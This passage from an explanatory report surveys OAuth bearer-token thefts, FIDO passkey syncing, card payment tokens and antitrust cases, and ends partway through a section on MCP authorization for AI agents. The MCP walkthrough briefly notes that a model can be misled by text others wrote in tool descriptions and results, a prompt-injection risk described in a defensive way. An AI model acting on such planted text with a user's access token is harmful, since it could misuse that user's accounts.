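The proof assumes attackers who run malicious websites or control the network. Lodderstedt and colleagues kept both types of attacker and added others that past incidents had shown to matter, including one who has already obtained an access token. A bearer token offers no defence against that attacker, even if the app and the provider follow the protocol correctly.

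### Token Binding and FAPI

Token Binding would have tied tokens to the browser or app that received them, with almost no work for app developers. The browser would create a key pair for each site and prove within the encrypted connection that it held the key. Servers could then bind cookies and OAuth tokens to that key.

The IETF published the Token Binding standard in October 2018. Chrome's developers decided that year to remove their support, judging that the benefit did not justify the work of maintaining it. Microsoft had built Token Binding into its Edge browser, but few sites would implement a protection that most visitors' browsers lacked. Chrome's decision was therefore enough to end the standard's prospects, even though it had passed through the IETF's open process. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention Token Binding only in passing and list only certificates and DPoP as methods in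 use.

The OpenID Foundation, an industry group that builds login standards on top of OAuth, wrote a stricter profile called FAPI, originally for financial services. A profile is a set of rules that turns a standard's options into requirements. FAPI requires bound tokens instead of bearer tokens. It at first required certificates for the binding, and its second version also allows DPoP.

FAPI spread where governments made banks share customers' data. Britain's competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to give other companies access to account data at a customer's request, and the body that carried out the order adopted FAPI. Australia and Brazil also built their data-sharing schemes on it. Holder binding in OAuth can therefore work at national scale. However, these schemes had a regulator who could compel the banks, a known list of participants, and accounts valuable enough to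 justify the expense, all of which a typical photo service lacks.

### The token thefts of 2025 and 2026

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Companies used OAuth to connect it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Google reported that from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many of these companies' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). According to CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

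The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys that would let them into other systems. They also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20, twelve days after the thefts began. Revocation was quick once ordered, but the attackers had already taken much of the data. They deleted some traces of their queries, though victims could still check Salesforce's logs.

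In June 2026 attackers stole tokens again, this time through Klue, a business-intelligence company. Klue detected the intrusion on June 12 and traced it to an old credential, according to Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*. According to a Chinese-language report by 楊 (2026), *舊帳密成資安破口！Klue證實駭客入侵導致客戶資料外洩*, Klue had created the credential to test a connection that it later abandoned, but never disabled it. The attackers used it to install code that collected customers' tokens, then queried Salesforce for about 24 hours.

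The two reports name twelve affected organizations. Several were security companies, including Huntress, Recorded Future and Tanium. The password manager LastPass lost customer support records. 楊 quotes the security firm Obsidian as saying that the thieves did not need a password or a second factor, because Salesforce treated anyone with the token as Klue.

Klue had fewer known victims than Drift. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes both thefts to the ShinyHunters group and reports up to 700 victims for a year-long campaign. Poireault reports that a newer group, Icarus, claimed the Klue theft, so the attribution for Klue is uncertain. In a September 2026 case that affected more people than either theft, a browser extension for the video site Twitch sent the tokens of nearly 31,000 users to its operator's servers, according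 to The Hacker News' *Malicious Twitch Browser Extension Leaks OAuth Tokens From Nearly 31,000 Users* (2026).

Bound tokens would have helped against some of these thefts. Larsen and colleagues list the internet addresses that the Drift attackers used, which include rented cloud servers and the anonymity network Tor. Salesforce accepted the tokens from those addresses, so nothing tied them to Drift's own machines. But a thief who is inside a company's systems may steal the private keys along with the tokens, and then binding fails. If the keys had been in a hardware module, which uses a key without releasing it, the attackers would have had to work through the company's own systems and would have lost access once the company expelled them. Binding offers less protection against thefts like the Twitch one, because an extension inside the user's browser can often use the genuine app's keys.

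In an earlier stage of the campaign against Salesforce, the attackers persuaded employees to approve a malicious copy of a Salesforce data tool instead of stealing tokens. The employees signed in to the real Salesforce and agreed to a real request without knowing that the tool was malicious, so no token binding could have prevented the attack. Microsoft responded by adding monitoring that flags unusual behaviour by connected apps and scores their permissions for risk. Like the British issuers' back-end checks, one company can introduce this monitoring without waiting for others to change. Developers now use OAuth to connect AI agents to their tools, which gives many more programs tokens worth stealing.

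### Login buttons, scopes and app review

OAuth 2.0 standardises how an app obtains a token but lets each provider decide what the token permits. To read Maria's email, an app asks Google for a scope named gmail.readonly or Microsoft for one named Mail.Read, then uses that company's own API. An app that supports both has to register with each company and maintain two sets of code. Bray's doubt in 2012 about moving code between providers has proved justified for access to data. Login is more portable because OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's standard built on OAuth, gives every provider a common way to report who has signed in.

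A site with a "Sign in with Google" button usually holds no password for the people who use it, and recognises them by an identifier that Google issues. If the site removes the button, it has to match those people to their accounts another way, usually by email address. If a hypothetical site had 40,000 members who signed in with one provider, and working email addresses for 95% of them, dropping that provider would leave 2,000 members without access. Members are locked in too, since someone who loses a Google account may lose every account that depends on it.

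New providers face the adoption problem described earlier, because few sites will add a button that few of their visitors can use. Established providers can also write rules in their favour. In 2019 Apple began requiring apps in its store that offered other companies' login buttons to offer Apple's too. It relaxed the rule in 2024 to accept another login service with similar privacy protections.

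App review gives a provider still more control. Google reviews apps that request access to the contents of users' email, and those that pass the data through their own servers also need a regular outside security assessment, which can be expensive for a small company. There are good reasons for these checks, as the malicious Salesforce tool showed. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store and disabled the Klue connection, which was in its customers' interest. But the same power would also let a provider delay or exclude an app that competes with its own products.

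The lock-in is weaker for login than for access to data. A site can show four login buttons with little extra work, as a shop accepts both Visa and Mastercard, and can add a password or a passkey. But Maria's Gmail messages are on Google's servers, and an app that needs to read them there must accept Google's scopes, its review and its decision about whether tokens must be bound.

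## FIDO, 2013 to 2026: from hardware keys to synced passkeys

"Sign in with Google" is only as safe as Maria's login at Google. If she uses a password, a thief can steal it with a fake login page and then enter every service that relies on that account. FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) replaces the password with cryptographic keys, now commonly called passkeys. FIDO's designers originally meant each key to stay on one device. Since 2022, Apple, Google and several password managers have copied passkeys between a user's devices, which makes them easier to use but weakens one of their protections.

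### Registering and logging in

A FIDO login involves the site's server, the browser and an authenticator, which is the device or software that holds the keys. The authenticator can be a phone, a USB security key or a password manager. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) describes the steps. Suppose Maria creates a passkey at an online shop, shoes.example.

1. The shop's server sends her browser a challenge, which is a fresh random value, and the domain name shoes.example.
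2. The browser checks that this domain matches the page it is showing, then passes the request to the authenticator.
3. Maria unlocks the authenticator with a fingerprint or a PIN. It creates a key pair for this shop only, keeps the private key and returns the public key.
4. The shop stores the public key with her account.

When she logs in, the shop sends a new challenge. The browser writes down the challenge and the address of the page, and the authenticator signs that record:

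signature = Sign(private key, a ‖ H(c))

Here c is the browser's record, H is a hash function, and a is the authenticator's data, which includes a hash of the shop's domain and a flag for whether the authenticator has verified the user. The shop checks the signature with the public key it stored. A thief who copies the shop's database gets only public keys, which cannot be used to log in.

Suppose Maria follows a link to a fake shop at sh0es.example. The criminal asks the real shop for a challenge and relays it to her browser. But the browser will not let a page request a key that belongs to another domain, and the authenticator holds no key for the fake one. Even if the fake page got a signature, it would contain the wrong address, so the real shop would reject it. Maria doesn't have to notice the misspelling, and she has no code to type into the wrong page, as she would with 3-D Secure's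 one-time codes.

The signature covers a random value, so it doesn't describe what Maria wants to do once she is logged in. *Authentication does not equal authorization* (White, 2026) points out that a passkey confirms who logged in but not what they intended. The first version of the browser standard included an optional transaction-binding extension, in which the authenticator would display a short text, such as an amount and a payee, and sign it. Browsers did not implement the extension, and the next version omitted it.

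### Attestation

A bank or an employer may want to know what kind of device holds the key. During registration, the authenticator can send an attestation, a statement of its make and model signed with a key built in by the manufacturer. The site checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, much as a shop terminal checks a chip card. An employer can then accept only models that protect the private key in hardware. Manufacturers put the same attestation key in large batches of devices so that sites can't use it to track one person.

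Attestation was always optional, and a site that uses it to accept only a few approved models shuts out every other manufacturer, including a new one with a better product. Attestation also needs upkeep. *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* (Thiers, 2026) lists it among the parts that FIDO must rework to withstand quantum computers.

### The Alliance and its board

Six companies formed the FIDO Alliance in July 2012 and announced it in February 2013. They were PayPal, the computer maker Lenovo, the chipmaker Infineon, the login software company Nok Nok Labs, and two biometrics firms, Agnitio and Validity. The founding press release, *Lenovo, Nok Nok Labs, PayPal, and Validity Lead an Open Industry Alliance* (FIDO Alliance, 2013), promised an open protocol that would work with fingerprint readers, USB tokens and many other devices. The Register (2013) noted that few members wanted to implement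 the standard and that it was unclear what happened to a credential when its owner replaced or wiped a device. The second problem led to synced passkeys nine years later.

Google joined the FIDO Alliance's board in April 2013. By October the Alliance had 53 members, 11 of them on the board (FIDO Alliance, 2013). When Apple joined in 2020, Nok Nok Labs said that all the major platform providers were now working together at board level (SecurityWeek).

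The FIDO Alliance's *Become a Member* says that Board and Sponsor members can vote in the working groups that write the specifications. Government members can take part without a vote. Associate members need a chair's invitation to take part under the *Membership Agreement* (2020), and they have no vote either. They pay $3,250 or $18,000 a year, depending on their size. Only Board members can chair a group or vote on creating one. A Sponsor can apply for a board seat after six months of active work.

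The FIDO Alliance's *Membership Agreement* (2015) gave the board sole authority to approve specifications, set no limit on the number of board seats and gave each board member one delegate. A finished standard needs votes from at least 66% of all eligible delegates. On a board with 40 eligible delegates, 27 would have to approve it, so 14 could block it. At EMVCo, only the six owners decide.

Apple and Google each formally have one vote among many in the FIDO Alliance. In late 2026 its president came from Google and its vice president from Apple, according to the Alliance's leadership page, *FIDO 리더십*. The board also included Microsoft, Amazon, Mastercard, American Express, Bank of America and rival password managers such as 1Password and Dashlane. But the platform companies' main advantage comes from their browsers and phones, which must support a login method for it to reach most people.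 The Alliance also set up working groups on AI agents in 2026.

That is why the Alliance took its design to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for browsers. The W3C's standard, Web Authentication (WebAuthn), covers a website's requests to the browser, and the Alliance's own protocol, CTAP, covers how the browser communicates with a separate authenticator such as a USB key. The W3C published WebAuthn in March 2019, a second version in April 2021 and a third on August 25, 2026. With the third, the W3C ratified passkey features that browsers had shipped since 2024, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

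### Why the keys began to sync

Security keys worked well where an employer could insist on them. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been phished on their work accounts since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. Few consumers bought keys for themselves. Phones and laptops could also store FIDO credentials, but each credential stayed on its device. A person with 30 accounts and three devices would need 90 registrations, and losing a phone could lock her out of any account she had no other way into.

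In a March 2022 paper, the Alliance acknowledged that FIDO had not spread widely among consumers, and blamed these inconveniences. It proposed letting a credential manager, the software that stores a user's logins, copy the private keys to all her devices. Google announced support in May 2022, and Apple shipped it that September. Maria then had to register once for each of her 30 accounts. If she bought a new phone, her passkeys appeared on it after she signed in to her Apple or Google account.

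The login messages barely changed, and the browser still checks the site's address, so passkeys still resist phishing. But a passkey now works on any device that gains access to Maria's credential manager, instead of on only one device. Apple and Google encrypt the keys so that only her devices can read them, and a thief who has her account password usually also needs the passcode of one of her devices. Maria's security at every site now depends on how well one company protects one account and how it handles account recovery.

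Attestation lost most of its value at the same time. A statement that a key was created on a certain model of phone proves little if the key can later move to another device, and Apple and Google don't normally attest synced passkeys. WebAuthn gained a flag that marks a passkey as eligible for syncing, but without attestation the site can't verify that the authenticator set it correctly. People can still get a device-bound key, but on Android and Apple devices they need a separate security key, according to passkeys.dev's *Device Support*.

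### The missing device signal

The designers tried to restore part of the link to a single device that syncing had removed. An extension called devicePubKey would have added a second key that never left the device. Each login would have included signatures from both the synced passkey and the device key. If a bank saw a familiar passkey with an unfamiliar device key, it could have asked for further proof before allowing a transfer.

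In November 2023, *devicePubKey → supplementalPubKeys* (Langley, 2023) replaced the devicePubKey extension with supplementalPubKeys, which allowed one or two extra keys, each belonging to either a device or a provider. The W3C group removed supplementalPubKeys in August 2024 because, according to *Drop the supplementalPubKeys extension* (Langley and Lundberg, 2024), it would not have two interoperable implementations in time for the third version of WebAuthn. Too few companies had built it, so no vote in the Alliance or the W3C was needed to defeat it.

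A third proposal is the credential manager trust group key, which would be shared by a group of devices that the manager already trusts. A device outside the group would usually get a new key, which could still alert a site to something unusual. Arnar Birgisson of Google presented the proposal to a W3C payments group in May 2026, according to the W3C's minutes (2026). The slide deck, *Credential Manager Trust Groups* (W3C, 2026), lists the concerns behind it. An attacker might hack the provider or phish the user's account with it, a provider might lie about its security, and a regulated company might need to know that a key cannot leave its device. The deck also argues that providers can demand more proof from a user than an ordinary website can, and should pass on the benefit.

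The proposal's prospects are uncertain. No browser had implemented it by October 2025, according to Corbado, a company that sells passkey software. The WebAuthn specification wiki still listed it as work in progress in April 2026, and the version of WebAuthn published in August 2026 does not include it.

NIST's digital identity guidelines have three levels of assurance. Guidance from April 2024 allowed federal agencies to accept synced passkeys at the middle level if the provider encrypted the keys and protected the account with more than one factor. The highest level still required a key that could not be exported from its hardware. NIST's 2025 revision kept that classification and required services at the middle level to offer a phishing-resistant option, which can be a synced passkey but not a one-time code sent by text message.

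### How much people use passkeys

Bhardwaj and Sastry produced the best independent measurement of how many sites offer passkeys. Their program visited the 100,000 most popular websites, looked for passkey buttons and recorded whether a page tried to use WebAuthn. It found support at 9,397 sites, or 11.3% of those it scanned. Support was about 20% among the top 100 sites and 6.9% in the bottom half of the list. Among banking and financial sites, 312 of 847 supported passkeys.

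The total overstates how many sites have added passkey support themselves, because it includes sites where a person can use a passkey only by signing in through a company such as Google. Three-quarters of the sites counted had a Google login. The program also missed 20 of the 163 sites listed in a public directory, partly because some sites offer passkeys only to people who already have an account. Bhardwaj and Sastry found that most major services offer passkeys alongside passwords instead of replacing passwords.

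The census counts what sites offer, so evidence about use has to come from companies with a commercial interest. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports figures from the password manager Dashlane for July 2025 to June 2026. Its users' passkey logins nearly doubled in a year to 2.5 million a month, and 57% of them stored at least one passkey, up from 40%. Passkeys accounted for 28% of their logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. People who pay for a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the general public's shares may well be lower.

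Even security professionals have been slow to switch to passkeys. In a survey by the security-key maker Yubico and the login company Okta, 87% knew about passkeys but 43% still logged in to work with a password (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). Services have been quicker to adopt them. In September 2026, Britain began offering passkeys to the more than 23 million users of its government login (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*). In Japan, more than 120 companies and services had adopted them by December 2026, over twice as many as a year earlier (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *「パスキー」導入企業・サービスが120を突破、フィッシング詐欺抑止に証券会社から注目*).

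The published success rates also come from companies with a stake in passkeys. Google reported in 2023 that about 64% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 14% of password attempts. Microsoft's figures in 2025 were 98% and 32%. The gap between the two companies suggests that they count attempts differently. People who have set up a passkey also tend to have a recent device that works, while password attempts may include guesses by strangers. Passkeys probably do fail less often than passwords, but these figures don't show how large the difference would be if the same people used both.

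### The password that remains

If an account accepts either a passkey or a password, a thief will attack the password. Enis Ulqinaku and colleagues tested this in 2021 with FIDO security keys. Their fake Google login page steered users from the key to a weaker method, then relayed what they entered to the real site. Of the participants who used a FIDO key as their second factor, 55% fell for it, and the researchers judged another 35% potentially vulnerable. Every site in the top 100 that supported FIDO also offered a weaker alternative.

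The experiment used security keys and predates synced passkeys, but the weakness is in the alternatives that sites keep for people who lose their keys. Syncing should make those alternatives less necessary, since a lost phone no longer means a lost passkey, yet few sites have dropped them. LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo Japan, has set a spring 2027 deadline for its users to move to passkeys, and Muncaster describes such deadlines as rare.

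Recovery also moves to the credential manager. If Maria loses all her devices, she has to convince Apple or Google that she owns the account, and a criminal who convinces them first may get all her synced passkeys. Laboratory research that Bhardwaj and Sastry review found that people considered passkeys more convenient than passwords but were confused about how syncing worked. That confusion could cause problems for someone who has to recover an account.

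A passkey also protects only the login. Afterwards the site gives the browser a cookie, which is usually a bearer token. An attacker who copies the cookie with malware can get into the account without the passkey, much as the Drift attackers used stolen OAuth tokens.

### Are passkey users locked in?

Critics argue that passkeys tie people to Apple or Google. People can copy a password into another company's software, but they never see a passkey's private key. If their provider has no export feature, then to switch they have to log in to each site and register a new passkey. If each site took three minutes, switching 60 accounts would take three hours.

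Two developments have weakened the charge. Users can now choose another company's credential manager on Android 14, iOS 17, macOS 14 and recent versions of Windows, according to passkeys.dev. The Alliance has also written a common format for exported credentials, CXF, and a protocol for sending them securely, CXP. Corbado describes both as standards for moving passkeys between platforms. In 2025, Apple added direct transfers between credential apps in iOS 26. Switching managers still requires both to support the transfer, so portability depends on each provider's willingness to let customers leave.

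Switching credential managers can also mean losing features. Delitz (2026), in *WebAuthn L3 Support in Credential Managers*, explains that a person's manager often determines which newer WebAuthn features work, regardless of what the browser supports. A site that needs a missing feature may tell her to use Apple or Google, which penalises her for choosing a smaller company. Delitz works for Corbado, which sells help with such problems, but the mechanism is plausible.

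Passkeys give websites more freedom than login buttons do, because a site stores the public keys itself and needs no approval from Apple or Google. It treats a key from a small password manager like any other. The lack of attestation makes small managers harder to exclude, since a site can't verify who made the manager. Sites that still accept passwords also reduce lock-in, because a user who leaves a passkey provider can still get into her accounts. If sites remove passwords before passkeys can be transferred between all providers, lock-in will get worse.

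### Was it a good trade?

Syncing gave up holder binding to a single device, yet it may have prevented more account takeovers than it caused. Write a for the share of users who adopt a kind of key, p for the yearly risk of takeover with a password, and q for the risk with that key. The share of accounts that the key saves each year is

a × (p − q).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 100,000 users and criminals take over 1% of password accounts a year. If 2% of users adopt device-bound keys that nobody can defeat, criminals take over 980 accounts a year. If 30% adopt synced passkeys, and criminals take over 0.1% of those accounts, the total is 730. Synced passkeys would be the better choice unless criminals took over more than about 0.93% of the accounts using them, which would make them almost as weak as passwords. This assumes that users who adopt either kind of key no longer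 have a password that a thief could use. Most sites today keep the password, so both kinds of key would prevent fewer takeovers there.

The strongest reason for doubt is that an average doesn't show whether losses happen together. A stolen device-bound key exposes one person's accounts, while a flaw at a large provider could expose millions of people at once. In 2022, attackers copied the encrypted vaults of LastPass customers and could then take their time guessing the master passwords. In 2023, an attacker tricked an employee of the software company Retool into giving up a Google account, found one-time login codes that Google had synced to it, and took over 27 customers' accounts. Neither case involved passkeys, which Apple and Google protect better than the secrets stolen in these attacks, but both attacks relied on copies that the owners had made for convenience.

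A person at high risk can still protect herself with a hardware key if her bank also removes the weaker ways to log in. The bank has less choice, because it can't easily tell a well-protected synced passkey from a badly protected one, and it may have to refund the customer if weak protection leads to fraud.

The case for syncing also doesn't fully justify losing the device signal. Maria's passkeys could have synced just as easily if her phone had sent a second signature that banks could ignore. Defenders of the extension for this signature would have had to show that sites wouldn't misuse it, since a site that demanded extra proof from every new phone would have brought back the inconvenience that syncing was meant to remove. The extension never got far enough for anyone to find out whether sites would misuse it.

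## Payment tokens and control of card routing, 2014 to 2026

Unlike a stolen passkey database, stolen card numbers are still useful to thieves because many online shops accept them. Since 2014 the card networks have been replacing stored numbers with payment tokens, which are substitute card numbers that work only in set circumstances. Payment tokens have little in common with OAuth tokens besides the name. They look like ordinary card numbers, so shops and acquirers can handle them with their existing systems.

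Someone has to turn the token back into the card number before the issuer can approve the payment. Visa and Mastercard usually do this for their own cards, which gave them a new way to keep debit payments off rival networks.

### From card number to token and back

EMVCo published its token framework in 2014. According to *Tokenisation* (2016), a summary by the Berlin Group, a European payment standards group, the framework created two new roles. The token requestor, which may be a phone wallet or a shopping app, asks for tokens. The token service provider creates them and keeps a record, called a vault, of which card each token stands for.

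1. The wallet company, as token requestor, sends her card number to the token service provider.
2. The provider asks her bank whether to go ahead. The bank may first text her a code to check that she is the cardholder.
3. The provider creates a token, stores it in the vault beside the card number and restricts it to her phone. The phone also receives a secret key.
4. When Maria pays, the phone uses the key to compute a one-time code, or cryptogram, and gives the shop the token and the code.
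5. The shop's acquirer sends both to the card network.
6. The token service provider checks the code, checks that the token is in its permitted setting and looks up the card number.
7. The network sends the card number and the results of the checks to the issuer, which approves or refuses the payment.

A website that keeps Maria's card on file can also request a token that works only at that site. EMVCo (2024) calls this kind of limit a domain restriction control and considers such controls what distinguishes its tokens from a simple replacement number. The framework also allows limits by transaction type, date and sales channel.

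### What tokens protect

If criminals copy two million tokens from shoes.example, they can't spend them at an electronics shop, because the provider rejects them there. If they copied real card numbers instead, the issuers might have to replace two million cards. The provider can also unlink one token and leave the card working, so Maria can stop payments from a lost phone without disturbing her other payments.

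The weak point is step 2. Soon after Apple Pay launched in October 2014, criminals began adding stolen card details to their own phones, because some issuers barely checked who was adding the card. In those cases, the token securely tied the victim's card to the thief's phone.

The best-known measurements come from Visa, which said in June 2024 that tokens had prevented $650 million of fraud in a year and brought merchants more than $40 billion in extra online sales. Visa sells the tokens, and their effect is hard to isolate because wallet payments usually also require a fingerprint or a passcode, and large shops with good fraud controls may have adopted tokens first.

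More than half of Visa's online payment volume worldwide used tokens by December 2025, and the company wants to reach 100%, according to its product chief, Forestell (2025), in *From bot to buyer*. Visa (2026) reported that the tokenized share of transactions in its region covering Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 26% in 2023 to 70% in 2026.

### Mastercard's vault and the FTC

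EMVCo's framework allows companies other than card networks to be token service providers. Under the *Token Service Provider Registration Programme*, a company can apply for a provider code if it runs or plans to run such a service, and *EMV Payment Tokenisation A Guide to Use Cases* (2023) added an arrangement in which the provider is on the issuer's side. But the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that nearly all banks issuing Mastercard debit cards used Mastercard's service, and that Mastercard required a token whenever a customer loaded one of these cards into a wallet.

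That arrangement could undercut the choice of debit network that the Durbin Amendment gives merchants. Suppose a shop sends Maria's wallet payment to the domestic network STAR. STAR receives a token but has no access to Mastercard's vault, so it can't tell the bank which account to charge. The payment fails unless Mastercard converts the token.

The FTC alleged that Mastercard converted tokens for rivals when the customer paid in a shop but refused to do so for wallet payments online and in apps. If so, the refusal looks like a business decision rather than a technical limit.

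Mastercard settled in December 2022, and the FTC made the order final in May 2023. Mastercard must now give a competing network the card number when that network receives a token for a debit payment. It also may not stop competitors from offering their own tokens on Mastercard debit cards. The company told FOX Business (*FTC orders Mastercard to stop blocking competitor debit payments*) that tokenized transactions gave consumers and merchants more protection.

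Banks worried that the order would weaken data security and discourage innovation. FTC (2023) told the American Bankers Association that only authorized companies that had passed any necessary testing would receive the numbers, and that these companies already handled such data every day. It added that breaking the Durbin rules is an offence even without proof of harm, so the order isn't evidence of how much the refusal cost merchants.

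Fiserv, which owns STAR, asked the FTC to require Mastercard to also report whether the one-time code was valid and the domain restrictions were met. Without those results, an issuer sees only the card number and may refuse the payment as risky. The merchants' coalition, quoted by the convenience store trade group NACS, added that Mastercard's own policies forbade other token service providers from withholding data this way.

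The FTC left the order unchanged. It said that its silence on the check results did not mean it approved of withholding them, and it asked for evidence of harm. Nobody had much data on how often issuers declined payments sent over the rival route.

Even a few extra refusals can cancel the savings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival network would save the shop 10 cents on a $50 sale that earns it $10. The shop gains only if the rival route causes fewer than

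$0.10 ÷ $10 = 1%

more refusals, counting each refusal as a lost sale. Mastercard could comply fully with the order and still keep most of the traffic.

### The case against Visa

In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Visa for monopolizing debit payments. Its *Complaint* (2024) puts Visa's share at more than 60% of American debit transactions and more than 65% of those made online or by phone. Networks owned by neither Visa nor Mastercard had about 5% of online and phone debit transactions. The suit is mainly about contracts, but tokens help explain why those contracts are effective.

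The Justice Department calls a payment non-contestable if no rival network can carry it. Visa estimated that about 45% of its in-person debit payments were non-contestable, and the share was higher for remote ones. Tokenized remote payments may effectively be non-contestable too, since only a tiny fraction of them went over an unaffiliated network in 2023.

Visa charges a merchant its high list price on all its Visa debit payments unless the merchant sends Visa nearly every payment it can. The complaint gives the example of a restaurant with 100 debit payments, 50 of which only Visa can process. The list price is 50 cents per payment and the discounted price is 25 cents. The restaurant pays Visa $25 whether it sends all 100 payments at the discounted price or only the 50 that only Visa can process at the list price, so a rival would have to process the other 50 for free to match Visa.

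The same arithmetic works for any captive share. Let s be the share of payments that only Visa can carry, L the list price and d the discounted price. The most a rival can charge per payment is

(d − sL) ÷ (1 − s).

At the complaint's prices, a rival could charge about 19 cents per payment if 20% of payments were captive to Visa, and 8 cents if 40% were. At 60%, it would have to pay the merchant 12.5 cents to take each payment. Every token that a rival can't convert raises the captive share, so tokens can also make it harder for rivals to compete for payments that don't use them.

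Phone wallets could have competed with the card networks. Apple had millions of customers with stored cards and wide acceptance in shops, and Visa called Apple Pay an "existential threat" to its debit business. The Justice Department alleges that Visa paid Apple hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 under deals that barred Apple from building payment functions to compete with Visa. Apple Pay instead became one of the main ways people use the networks' tokens.

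Visa denies running a monopoly. In its answer to the complaint, reported by Payments Dive, it said that its conduct had legitimate business reasons and was good for competition. It had already asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the government's market definition left out other networks that move money between bank accounts, that the complaint did not allege prices below cost, and that the current contracts disproved any agreement not to compete. Judge John Koeltl refused in June 2025, holding in his Memorandum Opinion and Order that Visa was asking him to settle questions of fact too early. He did not decide whether the allegations are true.

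In August 2026 a magistrate judge gave the two sides in the case over Visa's debit business until January 29, 2027 to finish gathering evidence. Payments Dive expected a trial in 2028 unless they settle. The networks therefore have at least another year to build their systems for agents before a court rules.

### Tokens for agents

A token that works only on Maria's phone can be adapted to work only for her shopping agent. Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which uses what it calls agentic tokens, in April 2025, and Visa launched its equivalent, Visa Intelligent Commerce, the same week. In outline, Maria registers her card with the agent, her bank or the network verifies her, and the network issues a token for that agent. She can attach conditions such as a spending limit. To pay, the agent presents the token with fresh proof that the payment is within what she allowed.

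The shop also has to recognise the agent, because its fraud filters are designed to block automated visitors. Through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a shop learns which agent is visiting, which customer it represents and how it will pay. Forestell describes the protocol as open and compatible with other companies' protocols, and says Visa's role is the same whichever protocol an agent uses. This openness is easy for Visa to offer, since agents using a rival protocol can still pay with Visa's tokens. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) identified control of the token service provider's role as the strategic prize.

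In June, Visa (2026) announced the Agentic Directory, which lists the agents and merchants it has verified. It also announced a signal that shows issuers how trustworthy a token's history looks, and richer data on who is paying and where. Another addition, the Agent Score, rates how easily an agent can use a merchant's website. It doesn't measure whether the agent is reliable.

Visa's agent directory could help shops keep out impostors. But if many shops come to rely on it, a developer whose agent isn't listed may struggle to sell it to anyone, much as an app that fails Google's review can't read Gmail.

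So far there are few agent payments to control. *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months. The next day, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that agents were still making few purchases. Visa is also trying to attract software developers, and in November it released a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents.

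### What the issuer still can't see

If Maria gives her agent several instructions along with the token, the token can enforce only those that the network can compare with the payment.

| Maria's instruction | Can a restricted token enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Only this agent may pay | Yes, unless someone takes over the agent or its keys |
| Spend no more than $120 | Yes, if the limit is attached to the token and the network checks it |
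| Buy only from this shop | Yes |
| Buy before Friday | Yes |
| Buy road-running shoes in size 8 | No, because an ordinary payment request gives the shop and the amount, not the contents of the basket |
| Don't buy if she can't return them | No |

If the agent buys $110 trail shoes from the right shop on Thursday, every check succeeds. The token gives the issuer strong holder binding and some limited authority, but no evidence that the agent understood what Maria wanted. Richer data about the device or the agent don't provide that evidence either.

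Visa (2026) measured how often AI models misjudge a shopper's needs. It tested 22 models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer whose requirements emerged only in conversation. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, with pass rates from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. A model could fail by choosing a good product without asking enough questions to justify it, so the failure rate overstates how many customers would get the wrong item. A restricted token would not block a wrong choice within the customer's price limit.

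The FTC's order also appears to cover agentic tokens for debit cards, because it defines a Mastercard token as any payment token from a Mastercard service. Mastercard would then have to give a rival network the card number, but the order doesn't explicitly require it to pass on the results of the checks. That omission matters more for an agent's payment, because the checks could include whether the agent was genuine and had stayed within its limits. Without the results, an issuer that received the payment through the rival would see a purchase by a machine with no explanation. The order lasts ten years, and it covers neither credit cards nor Visa.

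## Connecting agents to tools: MCP authorization, 2024 to 2026

Besides making payments, an agent may read mail, search files or change customer records, and each of these tasks requires access to a service. In 2024 developers often had to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with a service. That November, the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which replaced those connectors with one common format. A company puts an MCP server in front of its service, and any application that supports MCP can then connect to it.

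OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted MCP within a year. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month by July 2026. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this isn't a count of users. MCP's first version had no authorization rules, but the protocol now relies on OAuth and its bearer tokens.

### One tool call

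Suppose Maria wants to return her shoes and asks an AI assistant to find the receipt in her email.

1. Part of the assistant, the client, asks the mail service's MCP server which tools it offers. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts.
2. The assistant gives these descriptions to its language model along with Maria's request.
3. The model picks a tool, such as search_mail, and writes the input "shoes receipt".
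4. The client sends the server the tool's name, the input and an access token.
5. The server checks the token, searches Maria's mail and returns the matching messages.
6. The assistant adds the messages to the text in front of the model, which answers Maria or calls another tool.

The client can keep the token away from the model, so a misled model can't easily leak it. But the model still decides which requests the client makes with that token, and other people wrote much of the text the model reads in steps 2 and 6.

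### Five versions of the rules

Authorization has been optional in every version of MCP. The table lists what each version asked of those who chose to use it.

| Version | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nothing | Any method that client and server agree on |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for every client | Automatic registration of clients, expiry of tokens |
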